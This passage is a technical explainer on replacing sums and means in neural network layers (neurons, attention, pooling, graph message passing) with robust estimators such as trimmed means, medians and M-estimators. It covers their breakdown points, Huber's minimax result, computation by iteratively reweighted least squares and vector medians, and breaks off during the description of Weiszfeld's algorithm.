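# Trimmed means, medians and M-estimators inside neural network layers

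## Why can one bad input spoil a neural network layer?

Most layers in a neural network repeatedly combine a set of numbers or vectors into a single one by a sum or a weighted mean. Robust aggregation replaces that sum or mean with an estimator that a minority of bad inputs can move only by a limited amount. The usual candidates are the trimmed mean, which drops the extremes and averages the rest; the median; and the M-estimators, which minimise a penalty on the distances to the data. All of them come from robust statistics, the study of how statistical procedures behave when the data break the assumptions behind them.

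The mean of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 is 1.0. Replacing one of the 1.0s with 50 raises the mean to 8.0, which is far from all seven numbers. Changing one of $n$ inputs by $\Delta$ moves the mean by $\Delta/n$, so someone who controls a single input can set the mean to any value. For example, using 694 instead of 50 gives a mean of 100. The median, the middle value in sorted order, stays at 1.0 after either replacement.

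### Four places where a network averages

The oldest is the neuron itself. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a learned weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a learned offset $b$, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$:

$$y = \varphi\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

As Bozyigit (2026) points out in *Beyond Weighted Summation*, the sum is the arithmetic mean of the products, multiplied by a scale factor and shifted by the offset, so it is sensitive to outliers just as the mean is. If the seven numbers above are the products, the outlier raises the neuron's sum from 7 to 56. Some choices of $\varphi$ cap the output, but the outlier then pushes the neuron to its cap, where the other six inputs hardly matter. Convolutional layers, the standard building block of image networks, compute the same kind of sum over a small window of the image.

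Attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, takes a weighted mean of vectors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined it as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)V$$

In an attention layer, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a query, a key and a value vector. The softmax function turns the dot products of a query with all the keys into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for that query is the weighted mean of the value vectors. A bad token can therefore distort the output both through its key, which can raise its weight, and through its value, which shifts the mean.

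The attention weights add a further weakness. Over unbounded inputs, no constant limits how fast the output of standard attention can change relative to its input, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020). Their argument starts from a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are then zero, so the weights are equal and its output is the plain mean of the tokens. If that token moves slightly away from zero, the output changes at a rate that grows with the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper limit. Bounding the inputs restores a limit, but that limit depends on the bound. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction as minor in practice, because a real transformer can receive only a finite set of inputs. The unbounded case is therefore a theoretical worst case, though a finite value such as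 50 among values near 1 still does plenty of damage.

Pooling layers shrink a grid of features to a summary. Average pooling is the plain mean,

$$y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i ,$$

and many image classifiers apply it once over all positions just before the final decision, so one position with a huge value shifts the summary of the whole picture. (Max pooling, the common alternative, keeps only the largest value. On the seven numbers its output goes from 1.2 to 50.)

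Graph neural networks work on nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or papers joined by citations. In the general scheme of Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, each node $v$ adds up messages from its neighbours $N(v)$,

$$m_v = \sum_{u\in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv}),$$

where $h_u$ is the current vector of node $u$, $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $M$ is a learned function. The node then updates its own vector from the total. Here an attacker need not alter any number, because a false edge adds a new data point to the sum. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, plotted one attacked node and found that about 25% of outliers pushed the result outside the convex hull of the clean points, that is, outside the smallest bulging region that contains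 them all. Nodes with few neighbours are the most exposed, since one false edge is a large share of what they add up.

In each of these places the mean solves a least-squares problem, because it is the value with the smallest total squared distance to the data. *Deep Declarative Networks* (2019) writes average pooling this way, and *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (Hou, Torkamani and colleagues, 2024) does the same for the neuron. Squaring gives the outlier its influence. With the estimate at 1.0, the six good numbers add 0.10 to the total and the 50 adds 2,401. Moving the estimate to 8.0 worsens the fit to all six good numbers but lowers the total to about 2,058.

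### Tukey, Huber and Hampel

Statisticians met this problem long before neural networks existed. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, traces it back to Gauss, who asked in 1821 which distribution of errors would make the arithmetic mean the best estimate and arrived at the normal distribution. Within a century almost everyone believed that errors were normally distributed, because mathematicians thought observation had established it and users of statistics thought it was a proven theorem. Yet Bessel in 1818 and Newcomb in 1886 had found that even high-quality measurements contain extreme errors somewhat more often than the normal distribution predicts. Hampel puts the share of gross errors, or blunders, in routine scientific data at 1 to 10 percent.

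On exactly normal data, the mean absolute deviation is 12 percent less efficient than the standard deviation as a measure of spread, where efficiency is precision relative to the best estimator. John Tukey showed in 1960 that departures from normality too small to notice in a sample reverse this ranking. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers Tukey's decisive contribution to be the recognition that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to deviations that look negligible.

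Peter Huber had trained in pure mathematics and spent 1961 to 1963 as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. There, as Buja (2008) records in *A Conversation with Peter Huber*, came Huber's first and most famous paper on the subject, "Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter", which appeared in 1964. It proposed estimators that lie between the mean and the median, and it gave the field a model of bad data:

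$$(1-\epsilon)\,P + \epsilon\, Q .$$

In Huber's model, a share $1-\epsilon$ of the data comes from the distribution $P$ of interest, and a share $\epsilon$ comes from an arbitrary distribution $Q$. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on robust statistical learning theory point out that the number of outliers in this model is random and their share is only close to $\epsilon$, whereas related models fix the number. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) traces the development from Huber's model to the "strong contamination" of the past decade, in which an adversary may look at the data before choosing which points to corrupt.

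The strong version with a fixed count naturally suits a network layer under attack. From here on, contamination means that arbitrary values have replaced some fraction of the inputs, below one half. The fraction must stay below one half because an estimator sees only the numbers. If four of seven inputs are corrupted to values near 50 and the other three are near 1, the sample looks exactly like a clean one centred on 50 with three outliers. Even below that limit, robust estimators can bound the error but not eliminate it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model quite pessimistic because, with a constant share of contamination, no estimator converges to the true value, however much data it gets.

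Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis, also from Berkeley, helped to supply the measuring instruments. The influence function describes how much an estimate moves when a tiny share of data arrives at a given value. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of inputs that an adversary must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For an estimator $t$ and a data set $X$ of $n$ points,

$$\epsilon^*(t,X) = \min_{1\le m\le n}\Big\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde X}\,\lVert t(X)-t(\tilde X)\rVert = \infty\Big\},$$

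where $\tilde X$ ranges over all data sets that differ from $X$ in at most $m$ points. On the seven numbers the mean has a breakdown point of 1/7 and the median one of 4/7, since with three bad values the middle one is still a good one. (Hampel counts the largest fraction an estimator tolerates instead, which gives 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. For many inputs the two conventions agree.)

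The breakdown point only distinguishes finite damage from infinite damage. If an attacker can move an estimate from 1 to 40 but no further, the estimator has not broken down, but the layer that uses it will still fail. Geisler and colleagues treat the breakdown point as a worst-case analysis and test their networks under bounded attacks, since a false neighbour in a real graph cannot carry arbitrary values. Huber thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 percent was just as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with one below 5 percent.

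### Attacks and how to score them

An adversarial attack alters an input so that a trained network gets it wrong. Hou and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker has the network's architecture, weights and gradients, from black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Both kinds of attacker have a limited budget for changing the input, and whether robust aggregation can help depends on the form of that budget.

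A sparse attack changes at most $k$ input coordinates, each by any amount. If $x$ is the clean input and $x'$ the altered one, this limit is written $\lVert x'-x\rVert_0 \le k$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. A few products in a neuron's sum then become extreme while the rest stay the same, much as in the seven-number example.

A small-change attack may alter every coordinate, each by at most $\varepsilon$, so that $\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$. For images, the usual $\varepsilon$ is too small for a person to see the difference. If the attacker changes each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, every product rises by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ and the neuron's sum rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Suppose all seven weights have size 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The products become 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so the mean and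 the median both rise from 1.0 to 1.1. The median doesn't help because there is no outlier to ignore. Every input is slightly bad, so the assumption of a clean majority fails at the first layer. Deeper in the network the disturbance may be less even, and robust aggregation could in principle help there.

In a patch attack, the attacker overwrites one connected region of an image with arbitrary content, as a printed sticker would on a road sign. The patch may cover only a small part of the image, but it corrupts every pixel in that region. A single wrong pixel affects one of the nine inputs in a 3-by-3 convolution window, whereas a window inside the patch contains only bad pixels, so robust aggregation within it is useless. Robust pooling over the whole feature grid may still work, provided each grid position depends on only a small part of the image.

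Two scores recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered them within a stated limit. Both matter, and a ratio of the two can mislead. Bozyigit tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without random noise (a milder test than an attack), and divided noisy accuracy by clean accuracy. The ordinary convolutional network scored 87.33% clean and 77.73% noisy, a ratio of 0.890. A version that blended three kinds of aggregation scored lower on both, with 86.37% clean and 77.52% noisy, but had a higher ratio of 0.898.

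The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs. It changes the weights but not how a layer sums its inputs, so it can be combined with robust aggregation, though the combination takes considerable computation.

A defence must also be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of that particular defence. An adaptive attack on a layer that discards outliers might keep its bad values just inside the range that the layer accepts. Many papers report results on AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. Hou and colleagues call the white-box attacks adaptive, but they use the word in a different sense, since the bundle stays the same for every defence.

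### Training losses, many machines and the forward pass

Machine learning uses robust estimators for three separate jobs. One is computing the training loss. If some training labels are wrong, training can use a loss that penalizes large errors less than the squared error does, such as the Huber loss, so that the wrong labels affect the weights less. But the trained layers add up their inputs as before, so a bad input at test time still does all the damage described above.

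Trimmed means are also used to combine messages from many machines, some of them faulty or hostile. In *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026), a server deletes a fixed number of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) defines the same trimmed mean and gives a condition for a good averaging rule when up to $f$ of $n$ inputs are bad. For every possible choice of the $n-f$ good inputs, the squared distance between the rule's output and their mean must be at most a constant $\kappa$ times their variance. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the good inputs vary more.

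The subject here is robust aggregation in the forward pass, where a robust estimator replaces a sum or mean inside the network as it computes an answer. The estimator has to run at every such place for every input, and training has to send gradients through it. The good inputs are also much less certain to agree than in distributed training, where machines that train one model on similar data estimate the same quantity, so a message far from the others is suspect. A neuron's products don't estimate a common quantity, and one of them may be large because the input contains the feature the neuron detects. For attention, *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (Racioppo, 2026) assumes a common quantity by modelling every token as a noisy reading of one shared direction. Under squared error, a single inconsistent reading can then pull the estimate arbitrarily far, which is the argument for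 a robust penalty.

Real layers may not satisfy such an assumption. Hampel warned that some outliers are genuine and may be the most important observations in the sample. Something similar may hold inside vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of tiles. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that attacks on these models exploit massive activations, a handful of internal values far larger than the rest, and that the extra tokens it trained as a defence learned to restore those values. An aggregator that discarded every extreme value might well discard these too. Hou and colleagues found that their robust substitute for the neuron's sum lowered accuracy on clean inputs, particularly in deeper networks, so they blended it with the ordinary sum.

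## How do trimmed means, medians and M-estimators resist outliers?

After one of the 1.0s becomes 50, the seven numbers in sorted order are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, and their mean is 8.0. The median and the trimmed mean need only this ordering. The median is still 1.0 (for an even count, it is the average of the two middle values). The trimmed mean drops the $m$ smallest and the $m$ largest values and averages the rest,

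$$T_m = \frac{1}{n-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m} x_{(i)},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of the $n$ inputs. With $m=1$ it drops 0.8 and 50 and gives 5.2/5 = 1.04. With $m=0$ it is the ordinary mean, and with $m=3$ it is the median of the seven numbers.

Trimming removes the 50, but the result is not exactly 1.0. On the clean numbers, trimming removes 0.8 and 1.2. With the 50 present, it removes 0.8 and the 50, so 1.2 stays in the average. A value of 5 million would have the same effect as the 50, because only its rank matters.

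The trimmed mean loses this protection if a second 1.0 becomes 50. Trimming one value from each end then leaves a 50 in the average, and the result jumps to 10.84. An attacker needs $m+1$ bad values on the same side to move the trimmed mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is $(m+1)/n$, or 2/7 here, as Rousseeuw (2019) notes for the general case in the course slides *Robust Statistics Part 1*. The table below replaces the three 1.0s with 50 one after another. Its last two rows are M-estimators with a threshold of 0.5, which the next part explains.

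| Estimator | No bad value | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 8.00 | 15.00 | 22.00 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 1.00 | 1.04 | 10.84 | 20.64 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Huber estimate | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With three bad values, the median rises to the largest good number but has not broken down.

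### Penalties

An M-estimator is the value $\mu$ that minimises a sum of penalties $\rho$ on the distances to the inputs:

$$\hat\mu = \arg\min_\mu \sum_{i=1}^n \rho(x_i-\mu).$$

If $\psi$ is the derivative of $\rho$, the minimum satisfies $\sum_i \psi(x_i-\hat\mu)=0$. We can think of $\psi(z)$ as the pull that an input at distance $z$ exerts on the estimate, and these pulls cancel at the minimum. The influence function is $\psi$ divided by its average slope over the clean distribution, so the estimator has bounded influence if $\psi$ is bounded.

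With the squared penalty, the pull is $z$, which grows without limit. Huber's penalty is quadratic up to a threshold $k$ and linear beyond it, so its pull never exceeds $k$. With $k=0.5$, the six good numbers pull with $6.0-6\mu$ and the 50 pulls with 0.5. The pulls cancel at $\mu=6.5/6$, or about 1.08. The truncated quadratic is flat beyond its threshold, so the 50 has no pull and the estimate is 1.0, the mean of the six good numbers.

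| Penalty | $\rho(z)$ | Pull $\psi(z)$, proportional to the influence function | Breakdown point, many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (mean) | $z^2/2$ | $z$ | 0 |
| Absolute (median) | $\lvert z\rvert$ | $\mathrm{sign}(z)$ | 1/2 |
| Huber | $z^2/2$ up to $k$, then $k\lvert z\rvert-k^2/2$ | $z$ up to $k$, then $k\,\mathrm{sign}(z)$ | 1/2 |
| Welsch | $k^2\big(1-e^{-z^2/2k^2}\big)$ | $z\,e^{-z^2/2k^2}$ | below 1/2, depends on $k$ |
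| Truncated quadratic | $z^2/2$ up to $c$, then $c^2/2$ | $z$ up to $c$, then 0 | below 1/2, depends on $c$ |
| Tukey's biweight | $\frac{c^2}{6}\big[1-(1-z^2/c^2)^3\big]$ up to $c$, then $c^2/6$ | $z(1-z^2/c^2)^2$ up to $c$, then 0 | below 1/2, depends on $c$ |
| Minimax concave | $\lvert z\rvert-z^2/2\gamma$ up to $\gamma$, then $\gamma/2$ | $\mathrm{sign}(z)(1-\lvert z\rvert/\gamma)$ up to $\gamma$, then 0 | below 1/2, depends on $\gamma$ |

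The last four penalties are redescending. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) distinguishes these by the slope of the penalty far from the estimate, which is positive for the median and Huber's estimator and zero for a redescending one. Welsch's penalty is a borderline case because its pull fades towards zero but never reaches it. The main definition in Koller and Mächler's *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase* (2024) requires the pull to be exactly zero beyond some finite distance, and they note that Welsch's penalty meets only a looser definition. The minimax concave penalty, which statisticians devised for choosing variables in regression, has a kink at zero like the absolute penalty. Its pull is strongest on the inputs closest to the estimate, so near the centre it behaves like a median.

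A redescending penalty rises and then flattens, so it cannot be convex, and the sum of the penalties may have several local minima. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) describes a tradeoff in which these estimators reject distant points completely but are harder to compute.

Rousseeuw's slides give a breakdown point of 50 percent for every bounded pull. That holds for Huber's penalty, but Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that estimators with a bounded penalty typically break down slightly earlier. The reason is simple to work through. Scale the penalty so that its maximum is 1, and let $A$ be the smallest total penalty on the clean data. Now add $b$ bad points, all at the same distant value. An estimate among the good points costs $A+b$ and an estimate at the bad cluster costs $n$, so the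 bad cluster becomes the minimum once $b$ exceeds $n-A$. As a share of all points this gives

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{1-A/n}{2-A/n}.$$

Huber adds bad points here, whereas the definition in the previous section replaces good ones. For the seven clean numbers and a truncated quadratic with threshold 0.5, $A$ is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.485. With a threshold of 0.1, the good numbers are far apart relative to the threshold, so $A$ rises to 3.75 and the formula gives 0.317. Adding four bad values to the seven would then be enough to pull the estimate away from the good ones.

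Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, shows that a redescending estimate is the highest peak of a smoothed histogram of the data, with the threshold as the width of the smoothing. In Tyler's simulation, 80 percent of the data came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 20 percent from a tight cluster around 5 with standard deviation 0.1. With a narrow threshold, the estimate landed on the cluster. But if the bad points are more spread out than the good ones, they cannot break the estimate down even when they are the majority. Redescending estimators therefore resist scattered outliers, but an attacker who can place several bad values close together has a better chance than the breakdown point suggests.

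### Huber's minimax result

Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, published in 1964 and reprinted in 1992, examines which M-estimator has the smallest worst-case variance. It uses the contamination model from the previous section, with normally distributed good data of standard deviation 1 and a share $\epsilon$ of symmetric contamination. The *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) goes through the argument.

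For large $n$, the variance of an M-estimator is $V/n$, with

$$V = \frac{E[\psi^2]}{(E[\psi'])^2}.$$

For the mean, $V$ is the variance of the contaminated data, which has no limit. If the pull never exceeds $k$, the worst contamination lies entirely beyond $k$, where every bad point pulls with full strength $k$ and adds nothing to the slope in the denominator. So

$$V \le \frac{(1-\epsilon)E_\Phi[\psi^2]+\epsilon k^2}{(1-\epsilon)^2\,(E_\Phi[\psi'])^2},$$

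where $E_\Phi$ is the average over the normal part. For Huber's penalty this bound is smallest when $k$ solves

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}-2\Phi(-k)=\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ the normal density and distribution function. The solution is about 1.95 for 1 percent contamination, 1.40 for 5 percent and 1.14 for 10 percent. More expected contamination calls for a lower threshold.

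Huber also proved that no other choice of $\psi$ has a lower worst-case variance $V$. The proof uses a distribution that is normal in the middle with exponential tails. Huber's estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimator for that distribution, so no other $\psi$ gives a lower variance there, and its own variance is no larger under any other allowed contamination. At 10 percent contamination, its worst-case $V$ is 1.49, compared with 1.94 for the median. On clean normal data, the mean has a $V$ of 1.

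The symmetry assumption matters a great deal for a layer under attack. Symmetric contamination makes an estimate noisier but does not push it in one direction. An attacker puts all the bad values on one side, which causes a bias that remains however many inputs there are. For bias the winner is the median, whose worst case in standard deviations is

$$b_0=\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{2(1-\epsilon)}\Big),$$

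or about 0.14 at 10 percent contamination, 0.43 at 25 percent and 0.97 at 40 percent. A Huber estimator with a threshold of 1.345 has a worst-case bias of about 0.18 at 10 percent.

If shifting the data always shifts an estimator's output by the same amount, its worst-case bias is at least $b_0$. Huber constructed two contaminated distributions with the same shape, one centred at $+b_0$ and its mirror image centred at $-b_0$, each of which could have come from clean data centred at zero. The estimates for the two distributions must differ by $2b_0$, so at least one of them is wrong by $b_0$ or more.

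### Iteratively reweighted least squares

The mean can be computed with a formula and the median by sorting, but most M-estimators can't be computed either way. *Deep Declarative Networks* proposed robust pooling as a replacement for average pooling. *Embed optimization problems inside of neural networks*, a tutorial built on that work, implements robust pooling with Huber's penalty, and its implementation has to run an iterative solver in each forward pass.

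The usual method is IRLS, iteratively reweighted least squares. Write the pull as a weight times the distance, $\psi(z)=w(z)\,z$. The condition that the pulls cancel then becomes

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i-\hat\mu)\,x_i}{\sum_i w(x_i-\hat\mu)},$$

which is a weighted mean. *M-Estimators* derives the same form for regression and points out the catch: the weights depend on the answer. IRLS gets around this by repetition.

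1. Choose a starting estimate, for example the median.
2. Compute each input's distance from the current estimate and turn it into a weight. For Huber's penalty the weight is 1 up to the threshold and $k/|z|$ beyond it.
3. Replace the estimate with the weighted mean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving, or for a fixed number of rounds.

On the seven numbers with Huber's threshold of 0.5, starting from the median, the six good numbers get weight 1 and the 50 gets 0.5/49, about 0.01. The weighted mean is 1.083, and later rounds change it only in the fourth decimal place. Starting from the mean works too, though more slowly. At 8.0 every input is beyond the threshold, the good numbers get weights of about 0.07 and the 50 gets 0.012, and the estimate goes from 8.0 to 2.33, 1.24, 1.084 and 1.083. Huber's penalty is convex, so a poor start costs only time. (Its minimum need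 not be a single point, however. The tutorial notes that for two inputs four thresholds apart, a whole interval between them minimises the sum.)

The absolute penalty gives each input the weight $1/|z|$, which becomes infinite when the estimate equals an input. This always happens with the median of an odd number of inputs. The SAS manual *The ROBUSTREG Procedure* describes this weight function as unstable and seldom recommended. Implementations usually add a small constant to the distance to keep the weight finite.

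Redescending penalties need a good starting point. Suppose the truncated quadratic has a threshold of 0.5 and starts at the mean, 8.0. The nearest good number is 6.8 away and the 50 is 42 away, so every weight is zero and the weighted mean is 0/0. Moving the start slightly to either side doesn't help, because the total penalty is flat there. Starting from the median, the same estimator gives the six good numbers weight 1 and the 50 weight 0, and reaches 1.0 in one step. That step is itself a simple estimator, which averages the values within a fixed distance of the median.

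Welsch's weights are never exactly zero, but when the estimate starts at 8.0 with $k=0.5$, the largest is below $10^{-40}$, which rounds to zero in the standard 16-bit number format. A wider threshold doesn't always solve the problem. With a threshold of 45, all seven numbers count as inliers when the estimate starts at 8.0, so it stays there. The total squared penalty is about 2,058 at 8.0 and 2,025 at 1.0, so 8.0 is only a local minimum.

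The simplest remedy is to start from the median. Another is to start with a wide threshold and tighten it, as in *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing* (2010), where the weights depend on a "temperature". At a high temperature they fall off gradually with distance, and as the temperature drops to zero they approach a sharp cutoff. On the seven numbers, a first round with threshold 10 takes the estimate from 8.0 to 1.0, after which a threshold of 0.5 is safe. *Robust semiparametric inference with missing data* (2018), which uses Tukey's function for its better breakdown behaviour, also warns that the starting point must be chosen carefully.

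### Thresholds need a scale

A threshold of 0.5 suits numbers that differ by 0.1 or 0.2. Dividing all seven numbers by 100 turns the 50 into 0.5, which is within the threshold of the other six. The Huber estimate is then the ordinary mean, 0.08, which is eight times the clean value of 0.01. Multiplying the original numbers by 100 instead makes nearly every distance exceed the threshold, so the estimate is 100.25, close to the median. The same layer can produce large activations for one input and small ones for another, so a fixed threshold may turn a robust estimator into the mean without warning.

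The solution is to divide each distance by an estimate of the spread before applying the penalty. The standard deviation is a poor choice because outliers inflate it. For the six good numbers and the 50, the standard deviation is 18.5, so the 50 is only 2.27 standard deviations from the mean and isn't flagged by the common rule that flags anything beyond three. In fact, no value among seven numbers can lie more than 2.27 standard deviations from their mean. Rousseeuw gives an example with the logarithms of ten incomes, nine between 9.52 and 10.47 and one at 15.21. The outlier lies 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, but 31 units from the median when the unit is a robust measure of spread based on the middle half of the data.

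The usual robust choice is the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

$$\mathrm{MAD}=1.48\cdot\mathrm{median}_i\,\big|x_i-\mathrm{median}_j\,x_j\big|.$$

The factor makes the MAD agree with the standard deviation on normal data, as *Robust estimators* explains. For the seven numbers, the distances from the median are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 49. Their median is 0.1, which the factor scales to a MAD of 0.148, the same as before the corruption. Huber's usual threshold of 1.345 times the MAD is then 0.199, and the estimate is 1.04. This equals the trimmed mean because the pulls of 0.8 and 50 are both capped and cancel, so the estimate is the average of the same five remaining numbers.

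The MAD is zero if more than half the inputs are identical. This is a particular problem in neural networks, because many use the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero. A list of activations such as 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 is ordinary, and its median and MAD are both zero. Any nonzero value is then infinitely many MADs from the median. Code can set a minimum for the MAD, but that minimum is another fixed threshold.

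The *Short course on robust statistics* describes Yohai's 1987 procedure for regression, which finds a robust starting fit, uses it to estimate the spread, and only then minimises the penalty with that spread held fixed. One can also estimate location and spread together, but the joint problem is generally not convex even when the penalty is.

### Precision on clean data

Dropping or discounting good inputs wastes information, and statistical efficiency measures how much. The table gives efficiencies relative to the mean for large samples of normal data, with thresholds in standard deviations.

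| Estimator | Setting | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Median | none | 64% |
| Trimmed mean | 5% from each end | 97% |
| | 10% from each end | 94% |
| | 20% from each end | 87% |
| | 25% from each end | 84% |
| Huber | $k=1.345$ | 95% |
| | $k=1.5$ | 96.5% |
| Tukey's biweight | $c=4.685$ | 95% |
| | $c=3.14$ | 80% |
| Welsch | $k=2.11$ | 95% |
| Truncated quadratic | $c=2.795$ | 95% |

An efficiency of 64 percent means that the median needs about 1.57 times as many inputs as the mean to reach the same precision. The trimmed-mean figures follow from the variance formula in *The asymptotic variance of trimmed mean of a normal(0,1) distribution*. At 10 percent trimming they agree with *Robust estimators*, which gives a variance 1.06 times the mean's. Rousseeuw's slides mistakenly give the 25 percent trimmed mean an efficiency of 95 percent. They match it to a Huber threshold of 1.349, which is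 the trimmed mean's largest influence. The correct threshold is 0.674, and both estimators then have an efficiency of 84 percent. MathWorks lists 2.985 for Welsch's weights instead of the 2.11 above because its formula omits the factor of one half, which multiplies the constant by $\sqrt2$.

The mean loses its advantage quickly. When a tenth of the data comes from a normal distribution three times as wide, the mean's efficiency is about 70 percent, according to Hampel's *Robust Estimation* (1973). Relative to the mean's variance on clean data, the mean and the median then both have a variance of almost exactly 1.80, and Huber's estimator with $k=1.345$ has 1.30.

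All these figures assume that the inputs scatter symmetrically around one centre. When they do not, the mean and the median measure different things, and more data will not make them agree. If a feature is present at three of ten positions in an image, with value 1 there and 0 elsewhere, average pooling gives 0.3 and median pooling gives 0. In *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, Liu and Roberts (2026) similarly note that switching from mean to median in optimisation with noisy measurements may change the objective itself.

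For that reason, Liu and Roberts suggest the median-of-means when the goal is to estimate the mean. It splits the inputs into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. For data with finite variance, the number of samples it needs grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The corresponding guarantee for the plain mean, from Chebyshev's inequality, requires samples in proportion to $1/\delta$.

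The median-of-means resists contamination much less than the median does, because one bad value spoils its whole group. If 30 percent of values are bad and each group has five, the chance that a group is clean is $0.7^5$, or about 17 percent, so most group averages are corrupted. Liu and Roberts found that the error bound of the median-of-means depends on how large the bad values are, whereas the median recovers the true value with high probability whenever good values are in the majority.

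### A small change to every input

Every estimator in this section moves with its data. If all inputs increase by $a$, the sorted order, the distances between inputs and the MAD remain the same, so the output increases by exactly $a$:

$$T(x_1+a,\dots,x_n+a)=T(x_1,\dots,x_n)+a.$$

Adding 0.1 to each of the seven corrupted numbers raises the trimmed mean from 1.04 to 1.14, the Huber estimate from 1.08 to 1.18 and the truncated quadratic estimate from 1.0 to 1.1, just as it raised the mean and the median by 0.1 in the previous section. Preventing this shift would defeat the purpose of the estimator, because a genuine increase of 0.1 in every input produces the same numbers, and the output should follow it.

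Such an attack can shift the median, the trimmed mean and Huber's estimator with a fixed threshold by at most 0.1. Raising any input never lowers their output, so if no input rises by more than 0.1, the output cannot exceed what it would be if every input had risen by 0.1. The mean has the same limit, so the robust estimators have no advantage in the worst case. Their guarantee covers corruption of a minority of the inputs, but a small-change attack can alter all seven.

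Redescending estimators can be more sensitive than the mean to a small change in one input. Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 1.49, 2, 2 and 2, and the loss is a truncated quadratic with threshold 0.5. Starting from the median, 1.49, IRLS treats the three 1s as inliers and the three 2s as outliers, and settles at 1.12. If the middle input is 1.51 instead, the 2s become the inliers and IRLS settles at 1.88. Changing one input by 0.02 moves the estimate by about 0.75 and the mean by 0.003.

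## What changes when the inputs are vectors?

A median or a trimmed mean starts by sorting its inputs. Attention, pooling and graph layers average vectors, which have no natural order. Statisticians have extended the median to vectors in several ways that give different results.

### Medians for vectors

The simplest extension handles each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the inputs' values in each coordinate, and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts and trims those values before averaging the rest. Anderson and Phillips (2025) point out in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that the trimmed mean chooses which vectors to drop separately in each coordinate, so its output can combine pieces of different inputs.

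The coordinate-wise median can also differ from every weighted average of the inputs. For (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), each coordinate has the values 1, 0 and 0, so the coordinate-wise median is the origin. The weighted averages of these points form a triangle in which the coordinates add up to 1, so the origin lies outside it, while the mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is its centre. If each vector marks a different feature, the coordinate-wise median erases all three. The result also depends on the choice of axes. If the axes are rotated so that one points along (1,1,1), all three points have the same coordinate on that axis, about 0.58, and the coordinate-wise median lies in the plane of the triangle.

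The geometric median avoids both problems. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the inputs,

$$\hat\mu=\arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert y-x_i\rVert ,$$

so it extends the absolute penalty of the previous section from numbers to vectors. It rotates with the data and never leaves the region that the inputs span. For the triangle it coincides with the mean, by symmetry.

No general formula gives the geometric median, but Weiszfeld's algorithm approximates it. The algorithm is IRLS with the reciprocal of the distance as the weight:

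$$\mu\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i x_i/\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert}{\sum_i 1/\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert}.$$

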